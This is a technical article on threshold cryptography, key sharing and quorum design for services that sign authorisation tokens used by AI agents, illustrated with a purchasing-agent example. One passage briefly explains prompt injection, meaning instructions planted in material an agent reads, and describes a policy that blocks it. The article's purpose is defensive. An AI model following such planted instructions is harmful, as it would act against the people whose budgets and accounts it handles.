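# Threshold signing and Byzantine fault tolerance in services that issue authorisation tokens to AI agents

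## Tokens for AI agents and the key that signs them

An authorisation token is a short digital statement that a named program may do certain things until a certain time. It carries the signature of a service that its reader trusts. Web applications have long used such tokens to act for people inside other applications. For example, a scheduling app can read someone's calendar without learning the password. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with little supervision, now use these tokens too. An agent that can buy goods or change files needs to show each tool that it has permission, in a form the tool can check.

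The issuer is the service that decides on requests and signs tokens. The verifier is the tool or service that receives a token and checks it before acting. In the simplest arrangement, the issuer is one machine with one private signing key. Whoever controls that machine can forge a token granting any permission, and when it stops, no agent can get a new token. Two fields of computer science address these weaknesses. Threshold cryptography splits a key over several machines, so that a set number of them must cooperate to sign. Byzantine fault tolerance is the theory of how machines can agree on a decision when some of them fail or send false information.

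### One purchase, from request to order

Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to buy spare parts for a printer. It asks the company's issuer for permission to spend up to $500 at one supplier during the next ten minutes. The request names the agent, the supplier, the limit and the purpose, and the agent proves its identity with its own credential.

The issuer then checks the request against rules that people wrote in advance. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes such a system, which sits between an agent and its tools. Its sample banking policy allows one transfer within thirty seconds. The agent must already hold a valid permission to read the account balance, and its trust score, which drops after every refusal, must be at least 0.8. The policy also rejects a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has just read. This rule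 is meant to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. For the printer parts, a comparable policy would check whether this agent may buy from this supplier and whether $500 is within its limit.

If the request passes, the issuer writes the permission as a small data record, signs it and sends it back as a token. The agent attaches the token to its order. The supplier's ordering service, which is the verifier here, checks the signature and contents without having to call the issuer, and accepts the order if the total is within $500.

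### What the signature proves

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The issuer keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the issuer computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns "true" if σ came from that message and that private key. The check fails if someone alters the message, for example by changing 500 to 5000, and a person who knows only *pk* has no practical way to make a valid σ for a new message.

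NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also uses the term "signing key" for symmetric schemes, in which the same secret key creates and checks an authentication code. With such a scheme, every supplier that can check a token can also forge one, so an issuer with outside verifiers needs a scheme with separate keys for signing and checking.

A common format for the signed record is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, a piece of text made of named fields. The signature covers all of them. The token for the printer parts might contain these:

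| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| iss | issuer | the company's authorisation service |
| sub | subject, the agent that may act | purchasing-agent-17 |
| aud | audience, the intended verifier | the supplier's ordering service |
| scope | permitted actions | buy parts, at most $500 |
| exp | expiry | 14:10, for a token issued at 14:00 |
| kid | key identifier | the issuer's key "2026-b" |

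The verifier uses the key identifier to pick a public key from those it already holds, and checks the signature with it. It then confirms that it recognises the issuer, that it is the intended audience, that the time is not past 14:10 and that the order fits the scope. A dollar limit is hard to express in the usual format, since scopes in most systems are coarse labels such as "files:read". NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent identity, points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests for finer-grained permissions.

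A valid signature proves that the issuer set a limit of $500, but not that the agent still has $500 left to spend. In AgentCap, the gateway in front of each tool therefore checks the signature, then looks up the remaining budget and whether anyone has revoked the token. With a single supplier, the ordering service can track the remaining budget itself.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, note that revocation becomes extremely hard, perhaps impossible, when the receiver validates everything offline. They would accept the delay of an online check with the issuer in most cases. The other remedy is to issue short-lived tokens. A ten-minute token needs no revocation list if ten minutes of misuse is tolerable, but the agent has to return to the issuer for every further ten minutes of work.

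### Stolen tokens and delegated ones

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which the verifier accepts from whoever presents them. If the purchasing agent's token ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log before 14:10 can order parts with it. NIST points out in the same article that such credentials often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that agents that carry them across many tools add to the exposure.

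The remedy is to tie the token to a private key that only the agent holds. The issuer writes the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, into the token. In the version that Subramanian and Sengupta describe, the verifier sends the agent a random string, the agent signs it with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature. A thief who has copied the token but lacks the private key fails this check. A web standard called DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) serves the same purpose. *HTTP Signature Keys* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, defines how a caller can supply the public key that a server uses to verify its signed requests.

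Agents also hand work to other agents. Subramanian and Sengupta give the example of a travel agent program with a budget of $5,000 that passes flight reservations to a second agent and limits it to $1,500. The first agent signs a new token for the second and links it to its own. The rule is that authority may shrink on the way down and never grow. AgentCap puts this exactly. Let a token permit action *a* on resource *r*, for at most *b* calls, until time *e*, with *d* further delegations allowed. A child token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

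a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

Every chain is finite because *d* falls at every step. The verifier walks back from the last token to the first, checking each signature and each narrowing. It then checks the first token against the issuer's public key, because the whole chain gets its authority from the issuer's signature on that token.

Narrowing limits the amount each token allows but not the total across tokens, so somebody has to keep a record of spending. The purchasing agent, with a $500 limit, could sign two child tokens for $400 each, which together allow $800. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that in signed delegation chains generally, offline narrowing cannot determine which of two holders may use the last unit of a budget.

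### What agents change

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry body, argues that access systems built around long-lived human accounts fail for agents, which may exist briefly and act for many users at once. It proposes a short-lived identity for each agent and a fresh check at every critical operation, which would mean far more traffic for the issuer. AgentCap requires authority for each tool call, so an agent that makes two hundred separate payments under the sample policy needs two hundred tokens, whereas a person could log in once and work for hours under the same session.

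Practice lags well behind these designs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis in which non-human identities, including ordinary software accounts as well as AI agents, outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1 in company systems. It also cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that usually give broad access and do not identify the caller.

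Agents also work for long periods with nobody watching. An agent that starts a job in the evening may need a permission during the night that nobody foresaw. If the issuer is down then, the job stalls, and there may be no one awake to restart it. Asking a person to approve each step is a poor substitute, because people who see too many requests begin to click "allow" without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Designers can reduce the dependence on the issuer by giving tokens longer lives, but then a thief can use a stolen token for longer.

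Standards bodies have begun to adapt existing rules to these conditions. The main reference for tools is *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, through which AI models find and use outside tools and data. The July 2026 revision builds on OAuth 2.1, the latest draft of the web's usual framework for delegated access. Authorisation remains optional, but where a web-based tool server supports it, the agent's software sends a bearer token with every request, and the server must reject tokens issued for a different recipient. The protocol's companion document, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), recommends short-lived tokens and forbids servers to pass the tokens they receive on to other services. The revision also clarifies how software can request wider permissions midway and renew its access, which the Agentic AI Foundation connects with long-running agent tasks.

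Delegation is less settled. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth 2.0 handles one step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard covers verifying longer chains. Several IETF drafts address parts of the problem, including one on "transaction tokens" that carry the identity of user and agent through a series of calls. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in late 2026, though much of the discussion covered problems that are decades old. NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a demonstration project and asked the public questions including how to manage keys for agents and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action.

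The Model Context Protocol explicitly leaves the issuer's internal workings out of scope, so an operator can build the issuer from one machine or seven, as long as the tokens look the same to a verifier.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

A thief who steals the purchasing agent's bearer token can spend $500 at one supplier until 14:10, but one who steals the issuer's private key can write tokens for any agent, amount and expiry date. Verifiers will accept these tokens because the signatures are genuine. Policy checks do not help because the thief never sends the issuer a request. AgentCap stopped every attack in two standard test suites when the agent ran on the model GPT-5.4, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that the policy engine and the keys are safe.

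In 2023 that assumption failed at Microsoft. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the group Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese state, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to sign its own login tokens for Microsoft's hosted email. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion through an alert its staff had built on access logs that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence.

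The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had put the public keys for its consumer and business systems in one list, but had not adequately updated the software libraries that verifiers used to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, some applications, including email, accepted tokens for business accounts that were signed with a consumer key.

The key should also have been out of use by then, since Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The business system replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer system's keys by hand, and rarely. After a major cloud outage in 2021 linked to that manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. This spared the service further outages, but Microsoft had no automatic alert for the age of active keys, and a key from 2016 was still valid in 2023.

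How the group got the key is unknown, so it is hard to say whether splitting the key would have prevented the theft. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses. It first published an explanation involving a crash dump, a file that a computer writes when it fails, but later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key. If the group copied the key from one machine, splitting it would have left them with a useless fragment. Another hypothesis was that an insider took the key during its creation. Splitting could have prevented that only if no machine ever held the whole key, even at the start. Splitting the key would not have fixed the faulty libraries.

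Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft, write that recent incidents at large cloud providers have centred on stolen, altered or forged tokens. Their recommendations include using each signing key only for a fixed period, storing it in isolation and narrowly limiting what verifiers trust it for.

### Crashes, corruption and partitions

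An operator who runs the issuer across several machines, called signing servers, has to plan for different kinds of faults. Suppose five signing servers receive the $500 request.

If the power supply fails in one of the five servers, that server crashes and stops answering. A crashed server never sends a false message, but the other four cannot at first distinguish it from a slow one.

If an intruder takes over one of the five servers, that server could report to one server that the agent asked for $500 and to another that it asked for $5,000, or it could help sign a request that nobody made. A corrupted server may do anything, including behave correctly for months before it attacks. This is called a Byzantine fault.

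In a partition, the network between the machines fails while the machines themselves keep working. A cut cable might separate two servers in one city from three in another. Each group stops receiving messages from the other, just as it would if the other had crashed. If the company has $500 left in its budget and each group grants a $500 request, its agents hold permission to spend $1,000.

Engineers judge such a system by its safety, meaning that the issuer never issues a token it should not, and its liveness, meaning that it eventually answers every valid request. These conflict during the partition, because a group that waits for the other protects the budget but delays its agents. Zhu and Wang, who also use a purchasing agent with a $500 limit as an example, choose safety. Their protocol preserves the spending limit through crashes and partitions but does not guarantee that every isolated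 part stays available. They exclude Byzantine faults, so their guarantee does not cover an intruder inside the issuer.

The operator could easily protect the service against crashes by copying the signing key to all five servers, since any one of them could then keep issuing tokens while the other four were down. But an intruder would need to break into only one of the five to get the key.

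## Splitting one signing key among several servers

Unlike copying the whole signing key, cutting its digits into five pieces, one for each server, means that losing one piece destroys the key. Each stolen piece also leaves fewer digits to guess. The cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

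*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it together but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas with Shamir's method each scientist carries one number.

### Shamir's secret sharing

Two points determine a line, three a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To share a secret among five servers so that any three can recover it, someone chooses a polynomial of degree 2 whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. Each server receives the polynomial's value at a different point.

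Let the secret be 11, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. If the random coefficients are 5 and 3, the polynomial is

f(x) = 11 + 5x + 3x² (mod 17).

Server i receives f(i) as its key share. For server 1 the sum is 19, which leaves 2.

| Server | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key share | 2 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

The secret is f(0), and any three servers can compute it as a weighted sum of their shares. These Lagrange weights depend only on which servers take part. The weight of server i is the product of the fractions j/(j − i), with one fraction for each other participating server j. For servers 1, 2 and 3 this gives

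λ₁ = 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3

λ₂ = 1/(1 − 2) × 3/(3 − 2) = −3

λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3) × 2/(2 − 3) = 1

The weighted sum is 3 × 2 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 2 = −40, which is 11 modulo 17 because −40 + 51 = 11. If server 1 has crashed, servers 2, 3 and 4 use the weights 6, −8 and 3 and get 96 − 16 + 33 = 113, which is also 11 modulo 17. Some groups of servers have fractional weights, in which case dividing by 3 modulo 17 means multiplying by 6, since 3 × 6 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17.

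Suppose an intruder has stolen the shares of servers 1 and 2. From the same weights, the intruder knows that the secret equals 6 − 48 + f(3), or f(3) + 9 modulo 17. But server 3's share could be any number from 0 to 16, all equally likely, and each leads to a different secret, so the stolen shares don't rule out any possible secret. This holds however much computing power the intruder has, whereas most cryptography only makes an attack impractically slow. Real systems replace 17 with a much larger prime, which has 76 digits in one common signature scheme.

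Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The same approach suits keys that people need only after a disaster. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* gives the example of the root key that protects the internet's domain name system, which any five of seven key-holders can reconstruct.

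If the key had to be rebuilt for each signature, an issuer that signs tokens for AI agents all day would have the whole key on one machine almost constantly. An intruder on that machine could copy it, so splitting the key would add little protection. The servers therefore need a way to sign without any share leaving its server.

### Threshold BLS

The weighted sum that recovers the key also works inside an exponent, so the BLS signature scheme (named after its inventors, Boneh, Lynn and Shacham) needs very few changes to support threshold signing. In *tBLS*, Bacho, Boldyreva and colleagues (2026) describe a threshold version that they are proposing to NIST.

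In ordinary BLS, a hash function H turns the message m into an element H(m) of a mathematical group. The group has a prime number p of elements, so exponents work modulo p, just as the shares above worked modulo 17. The signature with private key x is

σ = H(m)^x.

In the threshold version, server i holds the key share sᵢ and computes a partial signature σᵢ = H(m)^sᵢ. It sends σᵢ to a coordinator, a machine that collects the partial signatures and needs no secrets of its own. The coordinator raises each one to its Lagrange weight and multiplies the results:

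σ = ∏ σᵢ^λᵢ = H(m)^(Σ λᵢsᵢ) = H(m)^x.

For servers 1, 2 and 3 in the example, the coordinator computes σ₁³ × σ₂⁻³ × σ₃. The exponents of H(m) add up to 6 − 48 + 2 = −40, so the result is H(m)^11. This is the signature that the key 11 would have produced, but no machine has computed 11. The partial signatures don't reveal the shares, because in a group of realistic size nobody knows a practical way to compute sᵢ from H(m)^sᵢ.

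The verifier uses a pairing, a function e that takes an element from each of two groups and lets exponents move from one side to the other: e(Aˣ, B) = e(A, Bˣ). The public key is pk = g^x, where g is a fixed public element of the second group. The verifier accepts the signature if

e(σ, g) = e(H(m), pk).

Both sides equal e(H(m), g)^x when the signature is genuine. This is the check for ordinary BLS signatures, so the verifier does not need to know that several servers signed. The coordinator can test a single partial signature the same way if it has that share's public key, g^sᵢ.

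Each server receives the message, does one exponentiation and replies, without needing to communicate with the other servers. In tests by Bacho and colleagues, making a partial signature took 0.81 milliseconds and checking one took 1.12 milliseconds. With 65 servers required, combining the partial signatures took 74 milliseconds when the coordinator checked each one first, and 7.7 milliseconds when it checked only the combined signature. The tests ran on one cloud machine, so the figures exclude network delay, which would probably be larger than the computing time for an issuer with servers in several cities.

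BLS signatures are also unique, meaning each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. Servers 1, 2 and 3 therefore produce the same 48 bytes as servers 2, 4 and 5. A coordinator that loses a reply can ask another server and still get the same signature for the token. But nobody can tell from the token which servers approved it.

### FROST

Many verifiers cannot check BLS signatures. JWT libraries more commonly support RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA. Ed25519, the best-known EdDSA scheme, is a form of Schnorr signature, which the FROST protocol can produce from shares of a signing key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) specifies the protocol.

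A single signer with private key x makes a Schnorr signature as follows. The public key is X = g^x. The signer picks a random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = g^r. It hashes R, X and the message together to get a number c, the challenge, and then computes

z = r + c·x.

The signature is the pair (R, z). A verifier recomputes c and checks that g^z = R × X^c.

The nonce hides the key only if the signer never reuses it. Suppose a signer with the toy key 11, again working modulo 17, uses r = 4 for two messages whose challenges are 3 and 5. The two values of z are 4 + 33 = 37, which reduces to 3, and 4 + 55 = 59, which reduces to 8. An observer with both signatures can subtract the first equation from the second to eliminate r, which gives 8 − 3 = (5 − 3)·x, or 2x = 5. The only solution modulo 17 is x = 11, the private key.

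When several servers sign, they have to produce a joint nonce that none of them knows. This is why FROST needs two rounds:

1. Each participating server i picks two fresh nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and keeps them secret. It sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ.
2. The coordinator sends every participating server the message and the full list of commitments. Each server computes a binding factor ρᵢ for every participant by hashing the public key, the message, the list and that participant's number. All servers can then compute the same R = ∏ Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ and the same challenge c. Server i replies with its partial signature

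zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ + λᵢsᵢc.

The coordinator adds the partial signatures. The nonce terms add up to r, the exponent of R, and the weighted shares add up to the key x, so the sum is r + c·x, as when one machine signs.

The second nonce and the binding factor prevent a forgery that worked against earlier threshold Schnorr schemes. In that attack, a corrupted server opens many signing sessions at once, chooses its own commitments after seeing the other servers' commitments, and combines the replies into a signature on a message that nobody approved. Because the binding factor ρᵢ depends on the message and every commitment, a partial signature made for one session is useless in another.

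Reusing nonces is as dangerous in FROST as it is for a single signer. If server i uses the same nonces dᵢ and eᵢ in three sessions, an observer of its replies has three linear equations with three unknowns and can normally solve them for the key share sᵢ. An attacker who already controls k − 1 other servers can then compute the whole key. Connolly and colleagues therefore require each server to delete its nonces after one use. An operator who restores a server from a backup taken between the two rounds could bring back nonces it has already used.

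Ordinary Ed25519 derives the nonce from the key and the message, so it does not depend on a good source of random numbers. This is unsafe in a threshold setting, because a corrupted server could start several attempts to sign the same message and change its own commitments each time. The honest servers would then reuse their nonces under different challenges, which would reveal their key shares. FROST servers instead hash 32 new random bytes together with the key share, which still gives some protection if the random number generator is weak.

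FROST signatures remain unforgeable when an attacker controls the coordinator and up to k − 1 servers, but Connolly and colleagues recommend that every server check what it is about to sign. An issuer needs these checks with any threshold scheme. If only the coordinator checks the $500 request against the rules and the other servers sign whatever it sends them, an intruder on the coordinator can obtain any token without stealing a key share. To get the benefit of splitting the key, the operator has to let each server check the request itself.

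The protocol does not guarantee that a signing attempt succeeds. If any server chosen for a session sends a bad partial signature or none at all, the attempt fails and the coordinator has to start again with other servers.

### Threshold RSA and threshold ECDSA

Many existing token verifiers use RSA, an older scheme. An RSA signature on the hashed message h is h^d modulo N, where d is the private exponent and N is the product of two secret primes. *Practical Threshold Signatures* (Shoup, 2000) splits d with a polynomial, and each server raises h to a power that depends on its share. As with BLS, the servers do not exchange messages with each other.

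In RSA, the exponents work modulo a number that the servers must not know, because they could use it to find the secret primes and so the key. Without that number, they cannot do the divisions in the Lagrange weights. Shoup multiplies all the weights by 1 × 2 × … × n, which is 120 for five servers. This turns every fraction into a whole number, and a short calculation with public values removes the extra factor at the end. Each partial signature comes with a proof that the server used its real share. The result is an ordinary RSA signature, which is 256 bytes long with a common 2,048-bit key.

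Shoup's scheme also needs a trusted machine to create the key, and the key's two primes must have a special form. *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer* (Damgård, 2000) removes both requirements, and signing is about as efficient. Servers could in principle jointly create keys of Shoup's special form using general methods for computing on secret data, but the paper dismisses this as extremely inefficient.

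ECDSA, another common choice for tokens, is the most awkward to split. The signer picks a nonce u, derives a number r from g^u, and computes

s = u⁻¹(h + r·x).

Servers can add two shared secrets without communicating, because each server adds its own shares. Here, however, they must invert one secret number, u, and multiply the result by another, x. *Honest-Majority Threshold ECDSA with Batch Generation of Key-Independent Presignatures* (Katz and Urban, 2025) uses a standard trick for the inverse. The servers create shares of a second random number, a, jointly compute the product w = a·u, and reveal w. An observer learns nothing about u from w, because a is random and secret. Each server then divides its share of a by w to get a share of u⁻¹. The multiplication takes extra messages, and the servers must also check that none of them cheated.

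The servers can do that work before any request arrives. In Katz and Urban's measurements, preparing one signature in advance took about 1.3 milliseconds on average, and finishing it took about 80 microseconds once the message was known. Such networks can hold many keys; Dfns, the key-management company where both worked, hosts about ten million.

The speed depends on stricter assumptions. Katz and Urban assume that a majority of servers is honest and that the coordinator follows the protocol. Their signing step also multiplies two shared values. With five servers, of which two may be corrupted, each value is shared using a polynomial of degree 2, so the product has degree 4 and takes five points to determine. The coordinator therefore needs a reply from all five servers, and a single crash stops the issuer from signing, even though three shares would be enough to rebuild the key.

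The table compares the schemes for an issuer that needs three of its five servers to sign a token. This version of ECDSA, however, needs all five. The last row shows an alternative without a shared key.

| Scheme | Rounds of messages | Signature size | Does an ordinary verifier accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold BLS | One request and reply per server | 48 bytes | Yes, if it supports BLS |
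| FROST with Ed25519 | Two | 64 bytes | Yes |
| Threshold RSA | One request and reply per server | 256 bytes with a 2,048-bit key | Yes |
| Threshold ECDSA | Several in advance, then one | 64 bytes with a 256-bit key | Yes |
| Three separate Ed25519 signatures | One request and reply per server | 192 bytes | No, it must count signatures |

RFC 9591 defines five versions of FROST, but only the Ed25519 and Ed448 versions produce signatures that existing EdDSA verifiers accept. The P-256 version uses the same curve as many ECDSA verifiers, but it produces Schnorr signatures, which ECDSA verifiers reject.

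FROST looks like the easiest fit for an issuer whose verifiers already accept Ed25519. BLS is simpler to run because its servers have no nonces to protect and no second round to wait for, but the operator would probably have to update the verifiers. Threshold RSA avoids the nonces, the second round and the verifier updates, but its tokens are larger and its keys are harder to set up.

None of these threshold protocols is yet a formal standard. RFC 9591 records only the consensus of a research group. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites proposals for threshold schemes whose output is interchangeable with that of the ordinary scheme. By November 2026 NIST had 60 preliminary proposals for signatures, encryption and related tools, including FROST, threshold BLS and several versions of threshold ECDSA. NIST had not set a deadline for the full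 submissions.

### Creating the shares

In the simplest arrangement, a trusted dealer chooses the polynomial and hands out its values. The dealer is a machine that generates the key, computes the shares, sends each one to its server over an encrypted channel and then deletes everything. A dealer can also split an existing key, so an operator can move from one signing machine to five without giving verifiers a new public key.

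A dealer could send a wrong share, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose server 2 receives 15 instead of 16. Servers 1, 3 and 4 can still sign correctly, so the issuer may appear to work for months. But servers 1, 2 and 3 would get 6 − 45 + 2 = −37, which is 14 modulo 17, and verifiers would reject the signature.

Verifiable secret sharing catches the error at the start. In the version by the cryptographer Paul Feldman, which RFC 9591 includes, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial. In the example these are A₀ = g^11, A₁ = g^5 and A₂ = g^3. In a group of realistic size nobody can read the exponents from these values, but server i can check whether

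g^sᵢ = A₀ × A₁^i × A₂^(i²).

For server 2, the exponents on the right add up to 11 + 10 + 12 = 33, which is 16 modulo 17. If server 2 received the share 15, the left side is g^15, so the two sides differ and the server stops the setup. The servers must also confirm that they all received the same commitments, or a dishonest dealer could give each of them a share that fits a different polynomial. Anyone can compute the public key of every share from the commitments, and the coordinator later uses these keys to find bad partial signatures.

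This check cannot show whether the dealer deleted the key. A dealer that keeps a copy can forge tokens for as long as verifiers trust the public key, and so can an intruder on the dealer's machine during setup.

With distributed key generation, no machine ever holds the whole key. Each server acts as the dealer for its own random secret. It chooses a polynomial, publishes commitments to the coefficients and sends one value to each of the other servers. Each server checks the values it receives, as above, and adds them up to get its key share. The private key is the sum of the secrets, which nobody computes. If five servers choose 4, 9, 1, 6 and 8, the key is 28 modulo 17, which is 11. Anyone can obtain the public key by multiplying the servers' commitments to their secrets.

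If a server receives a bad value, it sends a complaint to the others, which can then exclude the server that sent the value. All the servers must exclude the same senders, or they will add up different sets of values and get shares that do not match. The servers therefore need a way to agree despite faults, which a setup with a dealer largely avoids. A corrupted server can also influence the public key by waiting for the other commitments before it chooses its own polynomial. According to Bacho and colleagues, the security proof for threshold BLS still covers Torben Pedersen's protocol, the best known of this kind.

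The specifications of FROST and threshold BLS, like the ECDSA protocol of Katz and Urban, leave distributed key generation to other documents. An operator who wants it has to choose a second protocol and check that its security proof fits the signing scheme. For a small team that creates a key once every year or two, a dealer on an offline machine, with witnesses present, may be more reliable.

### Separate signatures instead of a shared key

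An issuer can also require three of five servers to sign a token without splitting a key. Each server creates its own ordinary key pair and signs the token separately. The coordinator attaches three signatures, and the verifier accepts the token if it finds valid signatures from three different servers on its list.

Servers that each sign with their own key need no dealer, joint setup or joint nonces. Each server can keep its key in standard security hardware, and the servers can even use different signature schemes. The token also shows who signed it, so if a forged permission turns up, investigators can see which three servers to examine. A threshold signature only proves that enough shares were used. An operator who uses FROST or BLS and wants the same information has to log the partial signatures.

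The extra work falls mainly on verifiers. Each must check three Ed25519 signatures instead of one, and the signatures take 192 bytes instead of 64. That hardly matters for a single order of printer parts, but the size grows with the threshold. The usual compact form of a JWT holds only one signature, so the token format has to change. Every verifier also needs all five public keys, and a new list whenever the operator replaces a server.

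Each verifier must also count signers correctly. If one accepts a single valid signature, or counts the same signer twice, its own service loses the protection and nobody at the issuer notices. Verifiers do make such mistakes, as in the Microsoft intrusion. A threshold signature is mathematically valid only if three servers agree to sign, so a verifier cannot make these counting mistakes.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a checker for separate signatures in a system that stops an AI agent when its behaviour drifts. The signers there are people who decide whether the agent may resume. Fernandez registered three of them, each with an Ed25519 key, and ran seven scenarios with 1,000 events each:

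| What the checker received | Signatures required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| One valid signature | 1 | Accepted |
| Two valid signatures | 2 | Accepted |
| Three valid signatures | 3 | Accepted |
| One valid signature | 2 | Rejected, too few |
| Two valid signatures | 3 | Rejected, too few |
| One valid signature and one forged with an unregistered key | 2 | Rejected, invalid signature |
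| The same signer twice | 2 | Rejected, duplicate signer |

The test shows that the program counts signers correctly in these seven cases, including the duplicate signer that a careless verifier might miss. Repeating the cases over many events adds little evidence, because the checker follows fixed rules and will almost certainly reject a duplicate every time if it does so once. The forgery scenario cannot measure how hard Ed25519 is to break, because a signature made with an unrelated key would not be expected to pass even in billions of attempts. The evidence for Ed25519's security comes from mathematical analysis, which Fernandez relies on for the accompanying proof.

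The scenarios also assume that an attacker holds only one key. Whether an issuer meets that assumption depends on how its servers are built and run. If all five run the same software and one administrator can log in to each of them, an intruder may obtain three keys as easily as one, and the checker will accept the resulting token.

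## Choosing how many servers must sign

An operator who splits the issuer's key over n signing servers has to choose the threshold k, the number of servers that must cooperate on each token. With a lower threshold, the issuer keeps working through more crashes, but an intruder needs fewer key shares to forge a token. The choice depends on f, the largest number of corrupted servers the operator wants the issuer to tolerate.

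### Three limits on the threshold

An intruder who controls f servers holds f key shares, and can forge tokens if that is enough to sign. Preventing forgery therefore requires

k ≥ f + 1.

Fernandez states the same condition for separate signatures: anyone who wants to capture the decision must compromise at least k signers.

Corrupted servers can also do harm by staying silent. The coordinator can then count on replies from only the n − f honest servers, so the issuer can be sure of answering valid requests only if

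k ≤ n − f.

The remaining limit concerns conflicting tokens, meaning two tokens of which the issuer may grant either but not both. Suppose the company's budget has $500 left and two agents each ask for $500. An honest server that has signed one of these tokens refuses to sign the other, but a corrupted server may sign both. Any two groups of k servers, drawn from the same n, share at least 2k − n members. If that number is greater than f, at least one shared member is honest and blocks the second token. The condition is 2k − n ≥ f + 1, or

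2k ≥ n + f + 1.

A group large enough to guarantee this overlap is a quorum. The argument works only if each honest server keeps a lasting record of what it has signed. If an operator restores a server from an old backup, the server may have no record of the first token and could sign the second, with the same result as if an intruder controlled it.

The last two limits together determine how many servers the operator has to run. Since k is at most n − f, 2k is at most 2n − 2f. It must also be at least n + f + 1, and both can hold only if

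n ≥ 3f + 1.

To survive one corrupted server, the issuer needs four servers and a threshold of three. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) derives the three limits separately for systems in which several AI validators approve an action. It notes that with exactly 3f + 1 servers, 2f + 1 is the only threshold that works.

If c honest servers may crash while f others are corrupted, the coordinator can count on only n − f − c replies. The same calculation then gives

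n ≥ 3f + 2c + 1.

Each corrupted server the issuer must tolerate adds three to the number of servers required, and each crashed server adds two. An issuer that must tolerate one of each needs six servers and a threshold of four. He and Yu cite a matching bound for Basilic, a consensus protocol that also counts crashes and corruption separately.

Many tokens do not conflict with any others. For example, the issuer can let any number of agents read the same price list, so two groups of servers with no member in common can safely sign two such permissions. These tokens need to meet only the limits on forgery and silence, which require n ≥ 2f + 1. Three servers with a threshold of two can then tolerate one corrupted server.

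### Five common settings

The table applies the three limits to settings an operator might consider. Its columns give k, n − k and 2k − n − 1.

| Setting | Servers needed to forge a token | Servers that may be missing | Corrupted servers survived without conflicting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3-of-4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

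The popular 3-of-5 setting resists forgery by two corrupted servers, but one corrupted server can get two conflicting tokens signed. Suppose an intruder controls server 5 and the coordinator, and two agents each request the last $500 in a budget. The intruder sends one request to servers 1 and 2 and the other to servers 3 and 4. All four servers see that $500 remains and sign. Server 5 then adds a partial signature to each token, which gives both tokens the three they need and lets the agents spend $1,000. No honest server has signed twice or broken a rule. Under 3-of-4, the same intruder would need two honest servers for each token, and since there are only three, one of them would have to sign both.

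Operators like 3-of-5 because it rarely stops issuing tokens. If each server is independently down 1% of the time, three or more of the five are down together for about 5 minutes a year. A 4-of-5 issuer stops when two or more servers are down, which happens for about 8.6 hours a year. A 3-of-4 issuer also stops when two or more are down, but this happens for about 5.2 hours a year because it has fewer servers that can fail.

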